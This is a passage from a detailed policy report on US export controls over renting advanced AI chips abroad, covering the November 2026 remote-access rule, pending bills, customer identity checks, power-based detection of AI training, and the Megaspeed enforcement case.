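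Chips going to American companies, or to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, are exempt from the five-country requirement if regular reports are filed. Stan says the companies must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24. Oracle, for instance, provides a cluster in Johor for ByteDance. It does not need a licence to bring more chips into Malaysia if the reports are filed, but it needs one to supply ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for anything other than recommendation.

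The other parts of the rule have less to do with renting. BIS made it harder for factories and packaging companies to treat chips from designers in certain countries as uncontrolled. It also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including an export classification for the weights of advanced AI models.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. They must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. Shipments already on their way when the rule came out have a separate 30-day allowance if they meet certain conditions.

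An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", whereas the usual penalty for acting without a required licence is a fine or a prosecution. The rule may use this unusual penalty because it is hard to identify an event for which BIS could require a licence. If an operator installed its chips in 2025 and has had the same Chinese customer ever since, nobody is now exporting the chips, reexporting them or changing their use. BIS can still refuse the operator its next shipment, and that threat may be enough to make a cloud company comply if it needs new chips every year or two.

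BIS also made claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals were lawful, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Two arguments could support treating some of those rentals as violations. One rests on the headquarters test, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* describes as covering chips that are "for" restricted companies. If an operator bought 2,300 chips because a Chinese customer had already agreed to rent them all, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer, regardless of whose name was on the invoice.

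The second argument concerns how the customer used the chips. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, points to a 2025 BIS warning that giving companies in China access to advanced chips for training AI models could trigger older controls on military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction. An operator that knew of such a use could have needed a licence under those controls well before November 2026.

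BIS's own advisory opinions, on which the industry had relied since 2009, weigh against this argument. As late as July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) advised that US export controls did not generally stop data centres from selling remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be shipped. Wiley Rein takes the same view of the law before the rule. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", and it would have had little need to extend the headquarters test if that test already covered renting. The operators have the stronger argument for ordinary commercial rentals, but probably not for rentals with a known military user.

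Future rentals also raise the legal question of whether taking on a new customer counts as a "transfer." An operator could argue that it does not, because the operator is still using its chips to provide cloud computing, as before. BIS would answer that the customer is the one really using the chips. A court may not rule on this for some time, because the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its authority, exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies. A company could still make the argument in defending itself against a penalty.

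### Data centres in the United States

BIS wrote section 744.24 to cover data centres "wherever located", but the section applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. It therefore does not apply when a company moves chips from Texas or Taiwan to a data centre in Virginia.

An American cloud company could therefore rent 15,000 B200s in Virginia to Tencent without a licence under the rule, although the same contract in Japan would be 45 times over the threshold. Freshfields notes that, under other laws, Americans may need a licence to support certain foreign activities even when nothing crosses a border, and that Treasury sanctions can rule out some customers altogether. But these restrictions depend on the customer or its activities, and would not normally stop a Chinese technology company from training a commercial model. The rule therefore gives Chinese companies a reason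 to rent more in the United States.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control "remote access" under the 2018 law, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly, whether the chips were in Virginia or Malaysia, and would no longer have to argue that a new customer amounts to a transfer.

The act would not ban anything by itself. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, users and countries need a licence, and it could decide to control very little. But the sponsors clearly want to restrict remote access. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), Ron Wyden, the leading Democratic sponsor in the Senate, called it a loophole that lets foreign countries get round export bans by logging in to servers over the internet. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that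 supports the bill, makes the same argument and names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The House and Senate versions share a title but would give BIS quite different powers.

| | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Requires licences now | Lets BIS write rules | Lets BIS write rules |
| Location of the chips | Outside the United States | Anywhere | Anywhere |
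| Users | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Any foreign person | Persons "of concern" from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Items | Advanced AI chips and servers | Any item under US export jurisdiction that poses a serious risk | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Service | Large volumes of computing power | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |

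The Senate bill would cover only items on the Commerce Control List, which describes the goods, software and technology that BIS considers sensitive enough to list individually. The House bill would also cover ordinary items that are not on the list. Its main safeguard is that the Commerce Secretary must first determine that use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie takes this as a sign that BIS might not restrict many online services.

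The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Freshfields reads this as requiring at least negligence about the fact that someone is using the item remotely, which is a lower threshold than the "knowledge" in the November rule. A provider that failed to make reasonable checks might be negligent even if it had no idea that its customer was Chinese.

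The Senate text of the *Remote Access Security Act* covers only access from outside the United States, so it would not apply to a Chinese company's staff logging in from an office in California. It is also less clear than the November rule about subsidiaries. The November rule covers ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, because of its ultimate parent. The Senate bill covers companies located or headquartered in a listed country and persons "subject to the jurisdiction" of one, so BIS might have to argue that a company in Singapore was subject to Chinese jurisdiction.

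The most developed criticism of the Senate bill concerns the last row of the table. The bill takes its definition of a cloud service from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which distinguishes three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents the machines and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider runs the machines and supplies tools for building or training something. With software as a service, the customer only uses a finished program, such as an email system or a chatbot.

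The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, objects in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a company could train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. It recommends adding platforms to the definition, and any managed service that lets customers train, fine-tune or run an AI model. This seems right if the aim is to control computing power, because the customer gets much the same result either way, and providers could otherwise avoid BIS's controls by adding a layer of software to the service.

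Covering software as a service, as the House bill appears to do, raises a bigger issue, because it would let BIS control who may use American AI models over the internet. IAPS describes a case where this issue has already come up. The Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls against military-intelligence uses. It defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country, but didn't make clear whether a model was exported when a foreign customer typed questions to it and its weights stayed in the United States.

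Anthropic shut off access to the models, so it presumably thought the letter covered remote use. IAPS is unsure whether current law supports that reading. It also warns that an overly broad bill would give the executive branch sweeping power over everyday software. But it suggests that Congress could use a software provision to specify what BIS may and may not do, so officials would have less reason to stretch laws written for other purposes.

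The bill's prospects depend on whether the Senate finds time for it. The House passed it in January with more than the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists Senate passage as still pending. Baker McKenzie doubted in January that the Senate would give it ordinary debating time, but thought it might pass by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. In July Freshfields gave the bill "a meaningful chance" and suggested that it could instead be added to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

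The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill and get it through both chambers, including a new vote in the House. The first version lapsed in the same way. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House took another nine months to pass it.

Even if the bill became law this month, BIS would still have to write the regulations, so Chinese companies could go on renting computing power in the United States for at least some months afterward. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate version would also require BIS to keep Congress informed before issuing the regulations, and would end its authority over remote access after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

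### The Cloud Security Act

A smaller bill would help the government learn about rentals in the United States without restricting them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), existing law prevents cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, and a provider that suspects misuse may fear breaking the law by reporting it. The bill would let providers report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers with ties to US adversaries.

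The bill's two sponsors describe it differently. Gottheimer says it gives companies the legal clarity to report bad actors, while Moolenaar says it will "require" them to protect their products by verifying who their users are. IANS describes the reporting as voluntary, which fits Gottheimer's account better. A voluntary system is weak because a provider that reports a paying customer could lose the contract to a competitor that keeps quiet.

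The bill also depends on providers having misuse to report. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia under its own name and trains a commercial model on them breaks no export rule, and the provider may see nothing suspicious. Reporting would be more useful if Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS used it to restrict such rentals, because providers would then know what counted as a violation. If neither bill passes by 3 January, both will lapse.

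## Can data centres tell who their customers are and what they are computing?

Data centres can usually identify large customers that do not hide who they are, and billing records show how many chips each customer has rented. They can often tell from power use whether a customer is training an AI model, but it is much less clear that they can tell what kind of model it is without looking at the customer's code or data. This limitation matters for ByteDance and any other customer whose rental is exempt only if the chips run commercial recommender systems. It does not matter for most customers, because the remote-access rule depends on who they are and how much computing power they get.

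### How a provider identifies a customer

Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to detect money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out AI chips. A provider would first collect the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it.

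The provider would check the customer's details against government registries and compare the names with the Entity List and the US sanctions list. It would also ask what the computing power was for. Once the rental began, it would keep records, watch for unexpected changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear sources of funding, logins from a country of concern, and requests for far more computing power than the leading models of the day require.

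The remote-access rule uses a slightly different test from beneficial ownership. A company with six Chinese investors holding 15 per cent each is 90 per cent Chinese-owned, but it has no beneficial owner under the 25 per cent test and may not have a Chinese parent company either. The due diligence that BIS requires has no such cut-off, so suppliers must also consider smaller holdings, but they may be unsure what to conclude from what they find.

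The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China makes the Chinese buyer responsible for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which leaves much of the screening to companies in the country the controls target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires applicants to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of what applicants certify, but this is probably harder to do in China than in Norway or Malaysia.

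### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

The rentals reporters have found are a poor guide to how well know-your-customer (KYC) checks will work from now on, because Chinese companies had little reason to hide when renting was legal. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, for example, appeared under its own name in Nscale's filings. A restricted company now has a reason to conceal its identity, since it might lose its contract.

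One way for a customer to hide its identity is to buy through a shell company, which has no real business of its own. A provider in Norway can look up a customer in Singapore's company register, but the listed owner may be another company in a country that keeps its register closed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking for such cases, which can include paying investigators for a report on the customer. That would be excessive for a small account but reasonable for an order large enough to reach BIS's threshold, which would cost about $27 million. An order that large from a new company with no products should itself raise questions.

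Resellers are probably a bigger problem, because they are a normal part of the business. Tencent's largest known deal runs through a Japanese cloud provider. An operator that rents chips to another cloud company sees that company's account and may never learn who logs in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule covers "direct or indirect access", so an operator that knows a reseller is serving a restricted company cannot treat the reseller as its only customer. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets. An operator can write that into its contracts, but it still depends on the checks made by the reseller and any further resellers.

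A customer can also spread its orders over several providers. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to detect this, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Providers could instead report large reservations to a government agency, which could add them up.

How much a customer gains by splitting its orders depends on what the threshold measures. Egan and Heim's threshold counts the total operations in a project, so a developer could stay below it by training a model partly with one provider and partly with another. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers also measure speed. BIS's limit is on speed, so moving from one large cluster to another would not help, since each would exceed the limit. A customer could still spread work over many small clusters at once, chiefly to run finished models, and KYC would not prevent this because each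 rental would be below the limit.

### Checking only the large customers

Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers using about as much computing power as the developers of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models at first. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power.

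BIS's threshold is much lower. Analysts commonly estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A customer with 330 B200s, just under BIS's limit, would need more than two years to perform that many. BIS also restricts more customers than Egan and Heim proposed. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and suggested requiring a licence only for companies on the Entity List.

One reason to have a threshold is that screening for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of which 100 are restricted companies, and its screening flags 90 per cent of the restricted companies and, by mistake, 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 restricted companies and 198 other customers. If it applied the same screening only to its 200 largest customers, of which 20 are restricted, it would flag 18 restricted companies and about four others.

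| | All customers | Large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers screened | 10,000 | 200 |
| Restricted companies among them | 100 | 20 |
| Restricted companies flagged (90%) | 90 | 18 |
| Other customers flagged (2%) | 198 | 3.6 |
| Total flags | 288 | 21.6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 83% |

If *r* is the share of customers that are restricted, *c* the share of restricted customers that the screening catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *cr* / (*cr* + *f*(1 − *r*)). The screening is equally accurate in both cases, so the whole improvement comes from raising *r* from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. This also leaves the provider with about 22 cases instead of 288, so it can investigate each one properly.

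These numbers are invented, and a real provider's may be very different. With the threshold, the provider no longer screens the other 80 restricted companies. That is acceptable if the aim is to prevent large training runs and each of the 80 rents only a few chips.

The share of correct flags is also a poor guide to how many restricted companies get through. If concealment cut the catch rate among large customers from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, 74 per cent of flags would still be correct, but the provider would miss 10 of the 20 restricted companies. A provider cannot easily measure its catch rate, because it does not know about the companies it has missed.

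### The January 2024 proposal

The KYC rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers checked theirs, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable AI model. Heim and colleagues would build on these duties by extending record-keeping to American customers at the frontier of AI, then having providers verify what customers report and cut off those that break the rules.

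The proposal would have produced useful information about rentals in the United States, the least certain part of the total. It would have been less useful abroad, because it applied only to American providers. It would not have covered a British company such as Nscale renting out chips in Norway. Identifying a customer also would not have obliged a provider to refuse it, so an American provider could have verified ByteDance's identity and kept renting to it.

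Heim and colleagues expected several objections to rules of this kind. American providers might lose foreign customers, including governments, that did not want Americans to hold their details. Data protection laws differ between countries, and AI developers could move to places with fewer checks. The objections about burden and privacy applied more strongly to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal than to Egan and Heim's scheme, because the proposal covered foreign customers of every size. In the example above, the proposal would have come closer to screening all 10,000 customers than to screening only the largest 200.

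BIS has not finalized the proposal. The requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed at the end of his first term, so the revocation left their legal basis in place.

### What banking suggests

Banks' experience with KYC checks suggests that the checks depend heavily on enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Banks reported far more transactions after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Some split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice Congress later made a crime.

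Shell companies have been harder to deal with. The Treasury had so much trouble with them that it required companies to report their owners from January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. Even the US government therefore cannot rely on the resulting register to find out who owns a new Delaware company.

American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Neither that spending nor the rise in reports after 1985 shows how much money laundering the checks prevent. Banking is weaker evidence that the checks work than that companies will carry them out when regulators punish those that don't.

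Cloud providers have some advantages over banks. A large bank has millions of customers, while a cloud provider may have only a few hundred large enough to matter. Payments can take seconds, but training takes weeks or months, so a provider that discovers a customer's true owner halfway through can still cut the customer off, although it cannot recall anything already downloaded. Chips also lose much of their usefulness for training when they are far apart, whereas money can be split up without losing value.

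But banks have more help than cloud providers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards for banks, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Cloud providers have no comparable system. Money laundering is also a crime in most countries, while renting chips to a Chinese company is normally legal under the host country's law. And few banks depend on one customer as heavily as Nscale depended on ByteDance in 2025. Such dependence gives a provider a strong reason not to question its customer closely.

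### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Providers learn a good deal about their customers' computing by running the machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of several to find out what data they collect.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
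| Billing records | Number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Readings from the cluster | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing how the program runs, probably making it slower |
| Readings from each machine | Chip and memory activity | Some do | Only by changing how the program runs, probably making it slower |
| Contents | Code, training data | Not normally | Does not arise |

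Billing records are the most reliable information and, for most purposes under the remote-access rule, the most useful. They give the number and type of chips, from which a provider can work out the TPP. They also give an upper limit on what a customer could have computed. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway could perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations in 30 days. Even at a realistic 40 per cent of that speed, they could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 within a month. The records do not show whether ByteDance used the chips to train such a model or for other work, such as recommending videos to TikTok users.

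Power and network readings give data centres some idea of what their customers are computing. A customer training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to or from the internet, while one running a chatbot exchanges data over the internet all day. Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs used such readings to sort AI workloads by type with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would carry over directly to commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

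### Telling training from other work

Training leaves a distinctive pattern in a data centre's power use. About once a second, the chips stop calculating to exchange results, and their power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. Power use is less regular when running a finished model, because it depends on when users send requests. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a mostly steady load that lasts for days or months, but one in which power can fall towards idle levels and recover within seconds.

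Data centre engineers already plan for the difference in power use between training and running models. They often install more servers than the power supply could support at full load, since servers rarely all peak together. A study cited by Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found that the servers' combined full load could exceed the supply by about 21 per cent if they were running models, but by only 3 per cent if they were training them, because training servers peak together.

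Three studies from 2026 tried to detect training automatically. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely report, including temperature, power and memory use. Taking these readings once a second does not slow the customer's work. The detector averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy across twenty kinds of disguised training, but only 42.6 per cent on the hardest kind.

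Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training and running 17 language models and performing 25 other tasks. Their detector could distinguish between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models not used to develop it. The best clue was a drop in power at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the model's weights, because the speed of that work depends mostly on the memory.

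They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule for spotting the brief dip in power raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

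One meter on a data centre's main power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this approach on simulated data. The method looks for the once-a-second cycle in power draw and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

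At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, a data centre doing no large-scale training would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for the day. At that rate, they still caught 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93 per cent more computing power.

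These results are encouraging, but none comes from a commercial data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, while a large training run uses thousands. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and they built their own model of how power varies when chips run finished models. They also warn that their method detects a regular cycle, which does not always come from training. A company running a finished model through a large batch of documents could produce a similar cycle.

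Both teams designed their methods for an outside inspector who does not trust the operator. An honest operator checking its own customers has an easier task, because it owns the meters and knows which chips each customer is using. An operator helping a customer hide its work could falsify the chips' own readings, so only a meter outside the operator's control would be of much use.

### What the recommender exemption requires a provider to know

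A provider cannot tell whether a rental is exempt just from knowing whether the customer is training or running a model. ByteDance has to train both its recommender systems and its language models before it can run them, so a provider that detects training still has to find out what the customer is training.

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson and colleagues tested recommender systems as a separate category. Older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, so they should use memory and the network differently from language models. Newer ones that resemble language models would be harder to distinguish from them. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not verify details such as the type of model or training data without seeing the customer's code or data.

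They suggest asking customers to declare what they are computing and checking whether the readings fit. If ByteDance declared that a cluster was choosing videos for TikTok users, its activity should rise and fall with the number of people watching. Two months of constant full load with little outside traffic would therefore be suspicious, but it would not contradict a declaration that ByteDance was training a recommender system.

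An independent auditor could inspect a customer's software under a confidentiality agreement, though many customers would resist. Some chips, including the H100, offer "confidential computing", which hides a customer's code and data from the provider. Heim and colleagues think customers might eventually use it to prove particular facts about a program without revealing the rest. For now it mainly makes it harder for providers to tell what their customers are computing. Egan and Heim note that some providers sell it because it prevents them from looking.

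A single inspection would not be enough either, because a customer can change what its chips are doing. Suppose ByteDance used 2,000 of its 2,304 B200s in Norway for recommendations and the other 304 for language models. If BIS counts only the chips doing restricted work, those 304 come to 10.9 million TPP, just under the limit. Moving another 30 chips to language models would put the cluster over the limit. The provider could keep the 304 chips on a separate network, so that its own records showed how many were available for language models. Unless someone regularly inspected the software, though, the provider would still have to rely on ByteDance to say what the other 2,000 were doing.

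## Can the US government detect and punish violations in other countries?

The US government can usually find a large data centre abroad, and it can make it hard for the owner to buy more American chips. It is much harder to find out who rents the chips, prove what a supplier knew and bring a foreign company to court. In the main test so far, BIS penalised the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed about two years after beginning its investigation, but a customer can train a large model in a few months.

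### What BIS has to work with

BIS learns of possible violations from tips, trade data, intelligence agencies and the records of chip companies. It also carries out end-use checks, in which an American official visits a buyer to see whether a controlled item is where it should be and whether the buyer is using it as promised.

Congress gave BIS $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026. That pays for roughly 500 to 600 staff, who also write the rules and process licence applications. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completes somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, but these cover about 60 countries and every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

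More inspectors would not solve the whole problem. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that officials on these visits often did not check whether the buyer was complying with its licence conditions, and often lacked the technical training to tell. That finding is old, but rentals make such checks even harder. An inspector can detect smuggling by counting the chips and comparing serial numbers. When a restricted company rents the chips, they stay in place, so the inspector has to read contracts, billing records and login data instead.

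GAO also reported in 2025 that the agencies running sanctions and export controls against Russia had not set targets clear enough to judge whether those measures were working. BIS will also have difficulty judging whether the remote-access rule works, because nobody knows to within a factor of two how much computing power Chinese companies were renting before it took effect.

### The Megaspeed case

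Megaspeed rents out AI chips in Southeast Asia. It was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with state ties, according to Tom's Hardware, and it quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), citing press investigations, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That is about 20 times BIS's annual budget. The news aggregator Crypto News Navigator reports 136,000 chips, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records.

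Megaspeed leased much of its computing capacity to Alibaba, which was generally legal at the time. Investigators suspected that it had also sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The two activities can look the same in trade data.

Bloomberg tried to tell them apart by comparing Megaspeed's imports with the data centre capacity the company had declared, and found that the imports were too large. Chips of these generations draw about 1.3 to 1.7 kilowatts each, so 136,000 would need around 180 to 230 megawatts before cooling. That is between a sixth and a fifth of all the data centre capacity operating in Johor, and would be difficult to overlook. A gap does not prove smuggling, since a company may buy chips before its buildings are ready. US officials also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian site tied to Megaspeed, according to Freedom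 1400, an American news site. Customers cannot use boxed chips, so this fits either onward shipment or a construction delay.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. According to a timeline later published by the Commerce and Justice Departments and summarised in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.

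Nvidia chips kept reaching Megaspeed after that. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced another $787 million of imports. These chips may have come from server makers or resellers, or may already have been on order. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described the inquiry, and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to ask the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed. The department had been investigating the company since the previous year.

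BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had happened (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

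Two weeks later, on 8 December, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing Shuwei Shao of conspiring with Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and others to divert Nvidia servers to China. The three allegedly acted for Megaspeed and its customers, according to *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (Chastain, 2026), which quotes the department's announcement. Shao heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed, according to *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (CBS News, 2026). The new charges add to earlier allegations about computers made by Super Micro (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

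Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Kondi is less sure about the shareholders, and describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A credible census would show how many of the 136,000 chips are still in Southeast Asia, but not who had been using them.

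Slow detection does not seem to have been the main cause of the delay. Commerce suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and had inspected it by June 2025, but the listing came 17 months after the inspection. In that time, a cluster like the one ByteDance rents in Norway could have trained about 25 models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

Agencies sometimes hold back a public penalty to protect a criminal investigation, which may explain part of the wait, and politics may explain some of it too. According to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025. They were added 11 days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following reports of a relationship with Alice Huang. YAC News, a little-known outlet, also alleges interference. According to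 its article *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer telephoned him. Commerce has not said who ordered this.

### Hidden shipments and visible data centres

Kondi's report for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, shows how little of the smuggling trade appears in public records. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. *Blacklisted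 Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports similar purchases by universities under US restrictions.

If each chip cost $30,000, the price the universities paid, the 50 shipments held around 450 chips. The universities' 56 chips bring the total to about 500. Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so Kondi's records account for fewer than one in a thousand. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips named in the documents.

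A data centre is much easier to find than a crate containing one server, because it takes a year or more to build, needs a power connection and stays in one place. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan would draw about 25 megawatts, enough to appear in a utility's records. But the smallest rental covered by the remote-access rule, about 333 B200s, would fill five racks and draw about 550 kilowatts. An inspector would have to go inside a large data centre to pick out those racks, and would need the operator's records to tell who was using them.

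Rentals leave no customs record of the customer, but they produce other evidence throughout. The customer pays every month, logs in every day and asks the operator's engineers for help. A smuggler, by contrast, needs no further contact with the seller after delivering a crate. Investigators can also obtain rental records from the operator, its bank and the company that supplied the servers.

Operators depend on spare parts as well. Meta reported that faulty chips or their memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a 2,304-chip cluster would have about 210 such faults a year. Engineers can clear some of them by restarting the machine, but an operator that cannot get replacements will gradually lose capacity. Buyers of smuggled chips in China have the same problem, though they can use the repair businesses that have grown up there.

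Smugglers can also change their routes. BIS now requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Malaysia and already required one for Vietnam, but most buyers in India, the other transit country Kondi identified, do not need one. Smugglers can send a crate through a different port within days, whereas a large data centre would take years to move out of Malaysia. BIS should therefore find it easier to enforce the rule against existing rental sites than against smuggling, if it can identify the customers.

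### Proving what a supplier knew

Whether a supplier has violated Section 744.24 depends on what it knew about the data centre's customers. A server maker that sold to Nscale might truthfully say that it had never heard of Spring, ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. The operator that signed the contract would find it harder to claim ignorance, although the real user may be buying through a reseller or shell company.

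Dates and payments are often the best evidence. If a Chinese company pays an operator in advance and the operator then orders a matching quantity of chips, the operator can hardly claim that it found the customer later. Documents and press reports have revealed billion-dollar prepayments linked to rentals of AI computing power, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). For rentals before November 2026, such payments would also support the argument that the chips were "for" a restricted company from the start.

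How much the government has to prove depends on the penalty it wants.

| Measure | What the US government has to show | Main weakness abroad |
|---|---|---|
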